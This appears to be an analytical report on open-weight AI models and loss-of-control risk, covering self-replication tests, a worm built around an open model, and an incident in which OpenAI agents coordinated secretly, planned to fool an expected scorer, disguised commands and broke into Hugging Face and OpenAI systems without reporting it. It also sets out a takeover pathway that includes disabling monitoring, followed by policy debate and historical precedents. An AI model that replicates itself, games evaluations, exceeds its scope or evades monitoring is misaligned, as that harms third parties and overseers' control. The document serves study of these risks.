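To escape control, an open model would have to get onto computers that its user doesn't own, keep running there, and spread faster than people could remove it. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models can copy themselves onto other computers. They told each model to break into another computer and set up a working AI model there.

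| Model | Successful copies |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (closed, nine months older than Opus 4.6) | 2 of 36 (6%) |

These figures exclude runs in which the model refused. The closed models had to copy an open Qwen model because they had no access to their own weights.

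The researchers also gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B running on a machine in Canada. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, the model spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each new copy breaking into the next machine. The researchers then ended the test.

The researchers made the task easy by giving each target one simple flaw and no defences. The models were also following instructions, so the test shows that they can copy themselves, but not that they would try without being told to. Air and colleagues cite earlier research in which over half of the models tested did try when they were under pressure and had access to suitable computers. Outside a laboratory, a model would also need other skills. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of some of these, including getting past identity checks to obtain money and keeping control of a network of machines.

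A simple calculation shows what a runaway model would need. Suppose each copy can attack n suitable computers before somebody removes it, and each attack succeeds with probability p. The number of copies grows only if

n × p > 1.

At a 33% success rate, each copy would need to reach at least four suitable computers. At 6%, the larger Qwen model's rate at the third step of a chain, it would need to reach 17. Real defences would lower the success rate further, and few badly protected computers have the expensive chips these models need.

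People might also release such a program on purpose. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that researchers from the University of Toronto and elsewhere built around an open model from 2025. The worm runs the model on the computers it takes over and uses it to plan the next attack. About 37% of its attacks succeeded from start to finish, although the researchers had given it ready-made tools for copying itself. A worm like this begins as misuse, but its makers might be unable to stop it, and no company can cut it off because it doesn't depend on a company's service.

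Open publication makes a model harder to eradicate. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. So even if defenders deleted every running copy of an open model, another program could download it again.

Leading developers have stopped treating the ability to replicate autonomously as a reason to hold a model back. Anthropic's first safety policy required stricter safeguards for models with this ability, but the 2026 version no longer does. OpenAI now only researches it. Air and colleagues don't attribute either change to competition.

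### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious public case of AI agents escaping their developer's control involved closed models. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research reported on the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI published its own account, which also covers what happened before and afterwards.

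| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, agents start leaving each other notes on an internal server |
| 26 May | Agents have found a way onto the internet. An OpenAI team notices some of this around the same time |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff on call decide that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes the server. OpenAI replaces it and resumes testing |
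| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and get online again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI gets another alert, realises that its agents were responsible and says so publicly |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

The server was there to supply the agents with software, because OpenAI had tried to cut them off from the internet and from each other. In July the agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. Some exercises were unintentionally impossible. Of the 898 exercises, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 included 93% of the exercises that agents discussed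 on the message board.

An agent given one of these impossible exercises discovered that it could leave messages by creating folders on the server. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents quickly worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise and could have passed by submitting it. But after reading the published ExploitGym paper, they assumed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI ran no such check. Hundreds of agents then spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected. Some risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the others, and about 7% of the transcripts show an agent disguising one command as another.

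This effort led the agents to attack Hugging Face, mainly because they were looking for clues about the scorer. They found login credentials that users had left exposed online, and on 11 July they got Hugging Face's servers to run their commands. In less than 13 hours they went from control of one small part of its systems to administrator access to several clusters of machines. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

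Many of them recognised in their written reasoning that this was out of bounds. One wrote: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it". According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a few considered telling OpenAI, and none did.

OpenAI did not stop the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended suddenly on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. This set off the alert that led OpenAI to discover what had happened.

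About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on both models to measure how well they could hack. It found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In OpenAI's tests, the tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that it uses in its products.

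The investigators had limited independence. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, but OpenAI chose which dates they could investigate, could remove confidential material from their report, and didn't let them run the main model. They also had so much to read that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse it. They say OpenAI removed nothing important without a note in the report. Readers on LessWrong still objected that the investigators couldn't examine the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems, so the only public account of it is OpenAI's.

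### What the attack says about open and closed models

Keeping a model's weights private doesn't guarantee control over it. OpenAI's problem wasn't unique. Britain's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested on hacking sometimes cheated, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

But OpenAI was eventually able to stop every copy of its model, along with models derived from it, and lock away the weights. If the model had been available to download, OpenAI could have cleaned up only its own machines. Someone who downloaded it could also accidentally recreate the conditions for the attack by giving agents an impossible task, leaving out the usual safeguards and letting them run for days.

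The attack also showed why defenders value open models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff needed AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. Safeguards on closed models blocked the work, so they ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the logs, and the stolen credentials in them, inside the company. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. Developers of closed models could solve part of the problem by loosening restrictions for vetted defenders, but those defenders would still have to send their logs to someone else.

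In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra gives her personal view that the attack was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects agents will soon be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. They could then disable the company's monitoring and recruit newer models as the company trains them. As staff handed over more of their work, the agents might gain control of the company, and later of the governments and armies that depended on its systems.

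A company supplies the computers, trains the stronger models and gives them access to its own systems, so none of this requires an open release. If Cotra is right about where the danger lies, open releases matter mainly because they put pressure on closed developers.

### The limits of a downloaded model

Setting off a similar attack with an open model would take a great deal of computing power. OpenAI's tests involved tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing just to have AI analyse what roughly 1,300 of those agents had done.

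In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander writes that he opposed OpenAI's original plan to be open because he imagined that anyone with a copy of an advanced AI could become a leading developer. Progress has since turned out to take enormous computing power, so most people who download a model can use it but can't build a better one. This matters because in many accounts of how people lose control, AI systems improve themselves or design their successors.

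Size also limits how easily a model can spread. Kimi K3, which runs best on at least 64 linked chips, could not run unnoticed on an ordinary office computer. The models that copied themselves in Air and colleagues' tests were much smaller, but one still had to transfer a file of about 119 gigabytes for each copy, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

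These limits may not last. People can improve a downloaded model at particular tasks without training a new one, as Z.ai did when it made GLM-5.2's base model much better at hacking. Some improvements are very cheap. A commenter on *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...*, a LessWrong post about the role of open models, gives the example of a tiny model that became competitive with leading ones at high-school mathematics after $4,500 of extra training, but remained terrible at everything else.

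A model that is good enough at hacking could also steal the computing power it lacks, so a shortage of computers may protect people least against the models that are best at hacking. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive worries that within 6 to 12 months a stronger group of agents, no better behaved than OpenAI's, could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers (Amodei, 2026). If open models stayed about four months behind closed ones, a model capable of this might be available to download between July 2027 and January 2028. Amodei's warning is only a forecast, from someone whose company sells closed models, and nobody has shown that such an attack is possible.

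### Less time to make stronger systems safe

Open releases could contribute to a disaster even if nobody lost control of an open model. They could help competitors catch up with the leading developer, which would then have less time to look for faults in its next system.

Open releases could lead to a loss of control in this way only if extra time would be useful and developers would use it for safety. Amodei thinks it would be useful now. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show much deception or cheating. Today's models give researchers plenty to study, and he thinks another year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. If only one developer took an extra year, and open models were four to seven months behind, it could expect them to overtake its own models unless their progress depended on copying its work.

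If a leading developer slowed down, closed rivals would overtake it sooner than open ones would. OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly released new models within days of each other, so the developer in second place is usually another closed one. Without open models, the leaders would still be in a hurry. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help develop ways to slow AI down. Clark reports that the statement blamed the "intense competitive pressure" that companies and countries face, and did not mention open weights. Open models probably add somewhat to the pressure on the leaders, but they are not its main cause.

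### Would six months be enough to prepare?

Alexander doubts that open models add much to the danger of a takeover. Nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably pursue what people intend, so closed developers have no solution for open developers to undermine. If closed developers did find one, he thinks they would have about six months before open models caught up, which they could use to warn everyone, prepare defences and work out a strategy. He thinks defenders would have the advantage even after that.

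Daniel Kokotajlo argues in the comments on the LessWrong post that six months would be plenty if AI were improving very fast. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build superintelligence, which was criticized in the post for mentioning open source only once, in passing. Kokotajlo replies that once AI research speeds up enough, being a year behind "means irrelevance". He argues that by the time a dangerous model was available to download, far stronger closed systems would be able to find and stop anyone who misused it. He says he isn't confident about this.

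Both arguments depend on the closed systems acting in people's interests. Developers of closed systems would also have to notice the danger before they could warn anyone. OpenAI announced what had happened within a day of linking its agents to the attack, but some of its staff had seen the agents break the rules almost two months earlier.

A delay also helps only if somebody uses it to prepare. The LessWrong writer had argued earlier that nobody has a plan for keeping open models under control. Most research on controlling AI assumes an operator who wants to stay in control. Closed developers generally do, even if they compete too hard. With an open model, some people will leave out the safeguards to save money, and others will deliberately let an agent act without restrictions to see what happens. In *AI 2027*, developers in early 2028 fear losing control of their best models. If open models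 were a year behind, anyone could run an equally capable one by early 2029.

This is a reasonable objection to Alexander, but it doesn't prove that the defences would fail. The world's computers might be much better protected in 2029 against a model that could have overwhelmed them in 2028. However, a slowdown that covered only the leading closed models could make an accident with an open one more likely, because open models would catch up before stronger systems were ready to help with the defence.

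### Halting what anyone can run

Governments might find it easier to stop developers from training stronger models than to stop people from using existing ones. Training a leading model takes a large building full of expensive chips. The commenter who gave the $4,500 example compares such a building to a uranium enrichment plant. Officials can find these buildings if they look hard enough, but it is much harder to find someone who adapts a small open model for a few thousand dollars.

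Open releases would make a halt useless only if models that are already public could escape control without another huge training run. No open model is known to have done this outside a test. If governments stopped large training runs now, the open models already released would help criminals, but the systems that Cotra and Amodei fear most would probably not get built.

That could change when open models reach the level of capability that worries closed developers today. The rules would have to be in place before the release and apply in every country with a capable developer, since people anywhere can download what one company publishes. A gap of four to seven months leaves very little time to negotiate such rules. Alexander expects the public to demand a ban after the first serious attack, but a ban would come too late to stop the copies already in circulation.

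Officials who wrongly believed it was already too late to stop dangerous development might not try to block training runs they could still prevent.

### Weighing deaths from misuse against the risk of takeover

Some people who worry a great deal about losing control of AI think open models do more good than harm for now. Ryan Greenblatt made this case in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (2025), before he investigated the Hugging Face attack. He guessed that publishing models able to give amateurs significant help in making biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a terrible pandemic. He thought this harm outweighed the ordinary economic benefits.

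He still thought that publishing such models probably did more good than harm, because they help outside researchers study AI safety and make the public more aware of what is coming. He estimated a roughly 30% chance of an AI takeover, and expected perhaps 20% of humanity, on average, to die from a takeover and other causes. For a world of eight billion people, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths. On those figures, a year of open releases would save more lives than it took if it reduced that toll by one part in 16,000.

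If open releases instead increased the toll by one part in 16,000, another 100,000 people would die, on top of those killed through misuse. Nobody can measure such small effects, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether open models make a takeover more or less likely. Greenblatt had reasons for his answer but no measurement. One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's large open models and mostly worked with small ones, which developers could keep publishing without releasing their best models. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain and thought it would shrink if closed developers gave outside researchers better access to their models.

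He called these releases "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and did not campaign for them. He wanted developers to remove dangerous virology material from their training data, and companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders much more strictly.

His view would change once models could speed up progress in AI methods by about 50%, or could survive and spread by themselves, because open models would then probably do more harm than good. Both conditions look closer than they did in 2025. Air and colleagues have shown small open models copying themselves between poorly defended machines. Amodei says progress has sped up since the summer of 2026 mainly because AI is getting better at building its successors. His evidence comes from closed models, but open models have lagged only slightly behind them.

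Greenblatt also considered whether people should oppose fairly safe releases now to set a precedent against dangerous ones later, which would make sense if release norms are hard to reverse. He was unconvinced, because opposing them would mean a bitter political fight over releases that might be beneficial, for a doubtful gain. He guessed that large companies and governments probably wouldn't want to publish the really dangerous models anyway. Moonshot and Z.ai have since released Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, though it isn't clear that either meets his conditions.

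## Have developers held back while rivals went ahead?

If release norms work like a ratchet, a developer that holds back should stop doing so once its rivals go ahead. Scientists and companies have sometimes held back anyway. How strongly each case counts as evidence against a ratchet depends on what they gave up by holding back, whether their rivals also held back, and how long the restraint lasted.

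### Nuclear fission, 1939–40

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that if each split released enough neutrons to split other nuclei, a bomb might be possible. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was working on the same question, and suggested keeping such results out of the journals so that Nazi Germany couldn't use them.

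Several physicists in America and Britain were willing to delay publication, but Joliot-Curie's team published in March and again in April. Joliot-Curie answered a later appeal by saying that the idea was reasonable but came too late, because the American press already knew about related work. Szilard and his colleagues gave up and published too. Two days after the second French paper, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German military about nuclear explosives. Developers who measure their models against what others have already released, a baseline that keeps moving, reason much as Joliot-Curie did.

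A year later, as Germany was overrunning France, the physicists managed to restrict publication. Gregory Breit, an American physicist, arranged for journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which asked authors to hold back anything of military use. Papers kept their submission dates, so the authors could still claim credit when the results came out after the war. Szilard also persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, rejected it and relied on scarce heavy water instead. The secrecy may have slowed them down, though historians disagree about how much.

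In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that they were keeping bomb research secret, and wrote to Stalin.

The physicists of 1940 had a common enemy, a few journals that handled nearly all the important results, and a way to withhold work without hurting their careers. AI developers can upload a model without asking any editor, and a company that withholds one loses sales as well as credit. More importantly, the physicists hid their results from Germany but kept working as fast as they could, and some of them went on to build the bomb. Their secrecy is a precedent for keeping model weights private, but it is weak evidence that competitors can agree to slow a race.

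### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists once agreed to pause some of their experiments. In the early 1970s they learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but postponed the experiment when colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other leading researchers asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or genes from animal viruses.

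No laboratory is known to have broken the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the danger, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued rules along these lines in 1976. It relaxed them over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

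The moratorium itself was a small burden, because it covered a narrow set of experiments for about seven months, before there was an industry to lose money. The later rules were a greater burden for some people. In the race to make human insulin in bacteria, a Harvard team had to take its work to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England. Genentech, a start-up founded in 1976, built its insulin genes from chemicals. The restrictions on human DNA didn't cover synthetic genes, and Genentech's team won the race in 1978.

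Asilomar is a better precedent for slowing down than fission, since the researchers gave up experiments they wanted to do, and scientists abroad joined them. But few laboratories could do this work, most depended on public money, and the main funder could cut off their grants. Leading AI developers have private investors and products to sell, which puts them closer to Genentech's position than to Berg's. The restrictions also ended because the evidence suggested the risk was small, whereas in the ratchet argument restraint ends because somebody else has gone ahead.

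### Meta and China pull in different directions

Meta shows that a company can reverse its own release norm. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was once the industry's best-known advocate of open models. But even in 2024 he said Meta wouldn't publish a model if a change in its abilities made that irresponsible, and in July 2025 he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. In 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without downloadable weights. *Open Questions On Open Weights* mentions that Meta still signed Microsoft's letter in July 2026. Meta therefore defends open release in general while keeping its strongest model closed.

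Meta's move to a closed model is evidence that a developer can turn away from open release, but it is a poor example of restraint. Meta may have given up little, because a closed model is easier to charge for and harder for rivals to learn from. The other big publishers of open models did not follow. Chinese companies kept publishing their best work, and most of the strongest open models now come from them.

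A limit on open releases in China would therefore matter more than anything Meta does, and there are a few hints of one. The Wire China reports that President Xi Jinping praised open source in a July 2026 speech but also warned about the pace of AI's advance, and it suggests that limits may now be necessary. Some Chinese developers already withhold or delay releases. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest 2025 model, and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks.

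The evidence that Beijing wants openness to continue is stronger. At the BRICS summit in New Delhi that September, Xi again urged countries to promote open source and sharing, this time alongside a proposed global pact on governing AI, according to Mejor Informado's *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA*. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile account of the American calls for a slowdown, reports that Moonshot published another strong model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. If Xi's warning was a signal to stop publishing, Moonshot did not act on it.

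### OpenAI shelves a model

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported on 28 September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

OpenAI's rivals did not wait. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. By 19 November, OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. It matched Fable 5.2 on one index of general ability and trailed it by three points on another, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

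OpenAI never released the model that failed its tests, but its customers waited at most about seven weeks longer than planned for a new one. This is a counterexample to the claim that no company will hold back in the middle of a race, though a small one, because OpenAI could expect to catch up quickly. If GPT-6.2 Astra fixed the faults, the tests worked as they should, and the later release wasn't a failure of restraint. Holding back would be harder if a fault took a year to fix while rivals kept releasing models.

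Both leading companies had also interrupted training that summer. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August after its agents went rogue. Anthropic then revealed that it had paused work on unreleased models for several weeks because of two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, Fortune, 2026). In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. Each company was reacting to problems with its own models, and neither made its pause conditional on the other's.

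### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Dario Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down before anything worse happened. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he argued that AI was improving too quickly for safety work to keep up, partly because AI systems now help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also thought every leading company should act as if it had been responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

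By "pacing" Amodei doesn't mean a halt. Companies would go on training models but would take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. They check training as well as finished models, and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
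2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help to be legal.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check that everybody complies.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators are meant to let each company see whether its rivals are being careful, and so solve the trust problem in a stag hunt. Amodei didn't think companies had to wait for laws either. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that they "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime. He also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake America and its allies, and repeated his July call for tighter controls on chips.

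### Rivals agree, governments refuse

Sam Altman replied that he agreed, and that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. He promised to let in evaluators as well. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

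This show of unity was unusual, but apart from OpenAI's promise about evaluators, the replies committed nobody to anything. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and Musk didn't name a single policy. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic and OpenAI announced new models within minutes of each other. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Anthropic's Dianne Penn told CNBC, as quoted by Freedom Bunker.

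President Trump refused outright, saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Speaking by phone to the audience at a talk by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, he called the fears "a hoax". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Republic World's *WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!* reports that he also called opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China.

China's government didn't welcome Amodei's call either. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of global governance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei was asking for China's cooperation while also asking for stricter limits on its chips.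 He thinks the chip controls make a slowdown safe for America, but Beijing could easily see them as the purpose of the slowdown.

Trump did accept a weaker arrangement. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". Under its terms, each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, have a separate internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* adds that nobody can enforce the accord, and that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but didn't sign.

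Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as more or less settled. The accord might make companies more careful, but none of its four layers of control limits how fast they develop AI.

### What had changed by December

By 30 November, when Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, each of his steps had made some progress, but nobody had agreed to a common speed limit on AI development. Anthropic had agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and OpenAI had brought in what Mowshowitz calls "somewhat embedded evaluators". The accord had endorsed outside checks for the industry. The White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in the essay.

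He now asked Congress to write one into law, along with other rules, and described what Anthropic was doing in the meantime.

| | What Anthropic was doing | What Amodei wanted the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Before more powerful training runs | Before each frontier training run and before use inside the company |
| Outside checks | Evaluators with access like employees' | The same, plus mandatory tests by government or licensed testers, which could lead to a ban on release |
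| Wait before a new frontier model helps build later ones | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first |
| General release of new frontier models | On hold until its filters for misuse improve | Only after the mandatory tests |

Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model, the long and expensive first stage of training, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

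Anthropic probably lost less time than the full length of the delay. It continued its smaller research projects, which made up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company also used the delay for safety work, as a pause is meant to allow. It moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow. It found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

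Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing to go public, listing it among the risks to investors. The piece accepts that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble, but notes that Anthropic kept releasing products. Permanent evaluators could in principle check the dates, which is one reason Amodei's first step matters more than the length of this delay.

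The 14-day wait attracted the harshest criticism. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI past the point where Anthropic could stop it. Six waits of 14 days would then add up to 84 days of delay. By the same arithmetic, the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants from Congress would add up to between 12 and 18 months, about as much as the "extra year or two" he thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Both totals overstate the delay because they assume that no progress happens during the waits, when older models can still help with research.

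Anthropic says it may lengthen its own wait, but the gap between 14 days and 90 is a fair measure of how much a company that believes in slowing down will do by itself.

### Do the leaders gain from slowing down?

Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", or trying to use rules to lock in an early lead over newer rivals. He also suggested that the companies feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argued that incumbents with large legal teams would write the rules and shut others out. Developers of open models would have particular trouble complying with such rules, and with the safety tests Amodei proposed in July.

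The timing made people more suspicious. Anthropic had already filed confidentially to go public when the first essay came out, and the second appeared 11 days after a share sale that raised $81.3 billion. A reputation for care may well help to sell shares and AI models. It also helps with hiring. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". If he is right, this works against the ratchet, because one company's caution makes caution more attractive to the next.

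Some of what Amodei asks for would hurt a company in Anthropic's position. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than Congress does, and AI companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. Companies that capture a regulator usually try to get rid of both. The waiting period would also most hurt the developer with the best model. Amodei puts America's lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If each wait lasted the full 60 to 90 days and Chinese developers kept their pace, a six-month lead would be gone after two or three generations. His limits on chips and distillation are meant to prevent that.

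Anthropic has also lost some of its lead by holding models back. Amodei wrote in October that keeping Mythos from general release between February and June had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", though this is his own estimate. The Next Web described the same period more critically, saying that Anthropic withheld its most powerful model, called for an industry-wide slowdown, and then released the model anyway. By then, Anthropic had added the safeguards it was waiting for.

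A proposal that benefits the company making it can still be right. Suspicion about the company's motives is a reason to look hard at the details, especially who picks the evaluators and whether a small developer could afford to comply, but it isn't evidence of whether AI is moving too fast.

### Should one company stop alone?

Sacks's suggestion to companies that find their own models frightening was to slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Häggström, who thinks superintelligence could wipe out humanity, makes nearly the same demand for the opposite reason. He argues that someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever competitors do.

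This position is now called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Scott Alexander coined the name to argue against the position. He supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. In that case, he believes, people's best chance is for the leading companies to be ones that take the danger seriously. If those companies stop and their most worried employees quit, he argues, the race will go on without them. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason not to stop. He also thinks people who quit and raise the alarm have clearly had an effect.

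They disagree partly about whether one company's restraint would lead to wider restraint. A company that stopped alone could do more good than it would by competing carefully for years if its departure shocked governments into acting, but it would do little good if rivals simply hired its staff and took its customers. The cases so far can't settle this, because no leading AI company has stopped. Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted delays of weeks or a few months, which rivals did not match, and then carried on. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

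Mowshowitz doubts that staying in front is as useful as Amodei thinks. A company that races to the top of the market to set a good example also makes everyone else hurry. Amodei admits that leading speeds up the field and that a company can still set an example from second place, though less powerfully.

### Would a serious incident reverse the norm?

Alexander expects open release of the strongest models to end whether or not any company shows restraint. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* he argues that the public hates preparing for disasters but is eager to react once they happen, as it was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He predicts that criminals will use open models to do billions of dollars of damage, everyone will panic, and governments will ban open weights. He therefore sees little point in using up political goodwill to push for a ban now, when a strong and sincere coalition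 would oppose it and probably win.

His argument depends on a small disaster coming before a large one. This seems likely for hacking, since people attack computers every day and a government would act long before the internet collapsed. For biological weapons, he reasons that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An attack by post that might have killed one person would kill two, enough to bring in a ban.

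Bioterrorism is so rare that there may be no attack during the period when one would serve as a warning. Suppose AI doubled an attacker's effectiveness every three months. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective would take about nine doublings, or 27 months. If someone attempted such an attack once every five years on average, there would be a 64% chance of no attempt in that time. With one attempt a year, the chance would fall to about 11%. These rates are invented, but they show that the chance of a warning depends heavily on how often people attempt attacks. Alexander acknowledges the problem and answers that AI would probably make attempts more common as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone should get people's attention.

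He doesn't extend this reassurance to an AI takeover. A system clever enough to take over would try not to alarm anyone until it was ready, so people shouldn't count on a smaller warning first, and he thinks they should prepare in advance.

The events of 2026 give Alexander's prediction only modest support. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and within months the heads of the largest AI companies were asking for rules. But the American president called the danger a hoax and settled for a page of voluntary promises. The attack came from closed models and killed nobody, so it wasn't the kind of incident Alexander has in mind. It still suggests that a shock can change what developers say much faster than what governments do. If a worse incident did lead a country to act, that country would also need to be China or have some influence over China.

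## What could keep it possible to stop?

The ban that Scott Alexander expects after a serious attack would come too late for models already in circulation. Other proposals would take effect sooner. Some would prevent the release of dangerous models, or keep one such release from setting the standard for the next. Others would make published models less dangerous, or help developers and governments stop dangerous development together.

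### Opening models in tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose letting developers publish most models as they do now. Only vetted researchers could download models that are above a danger threshold but useful to science. Others could experiment with those models in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already give sensitive data only to approved researchers.

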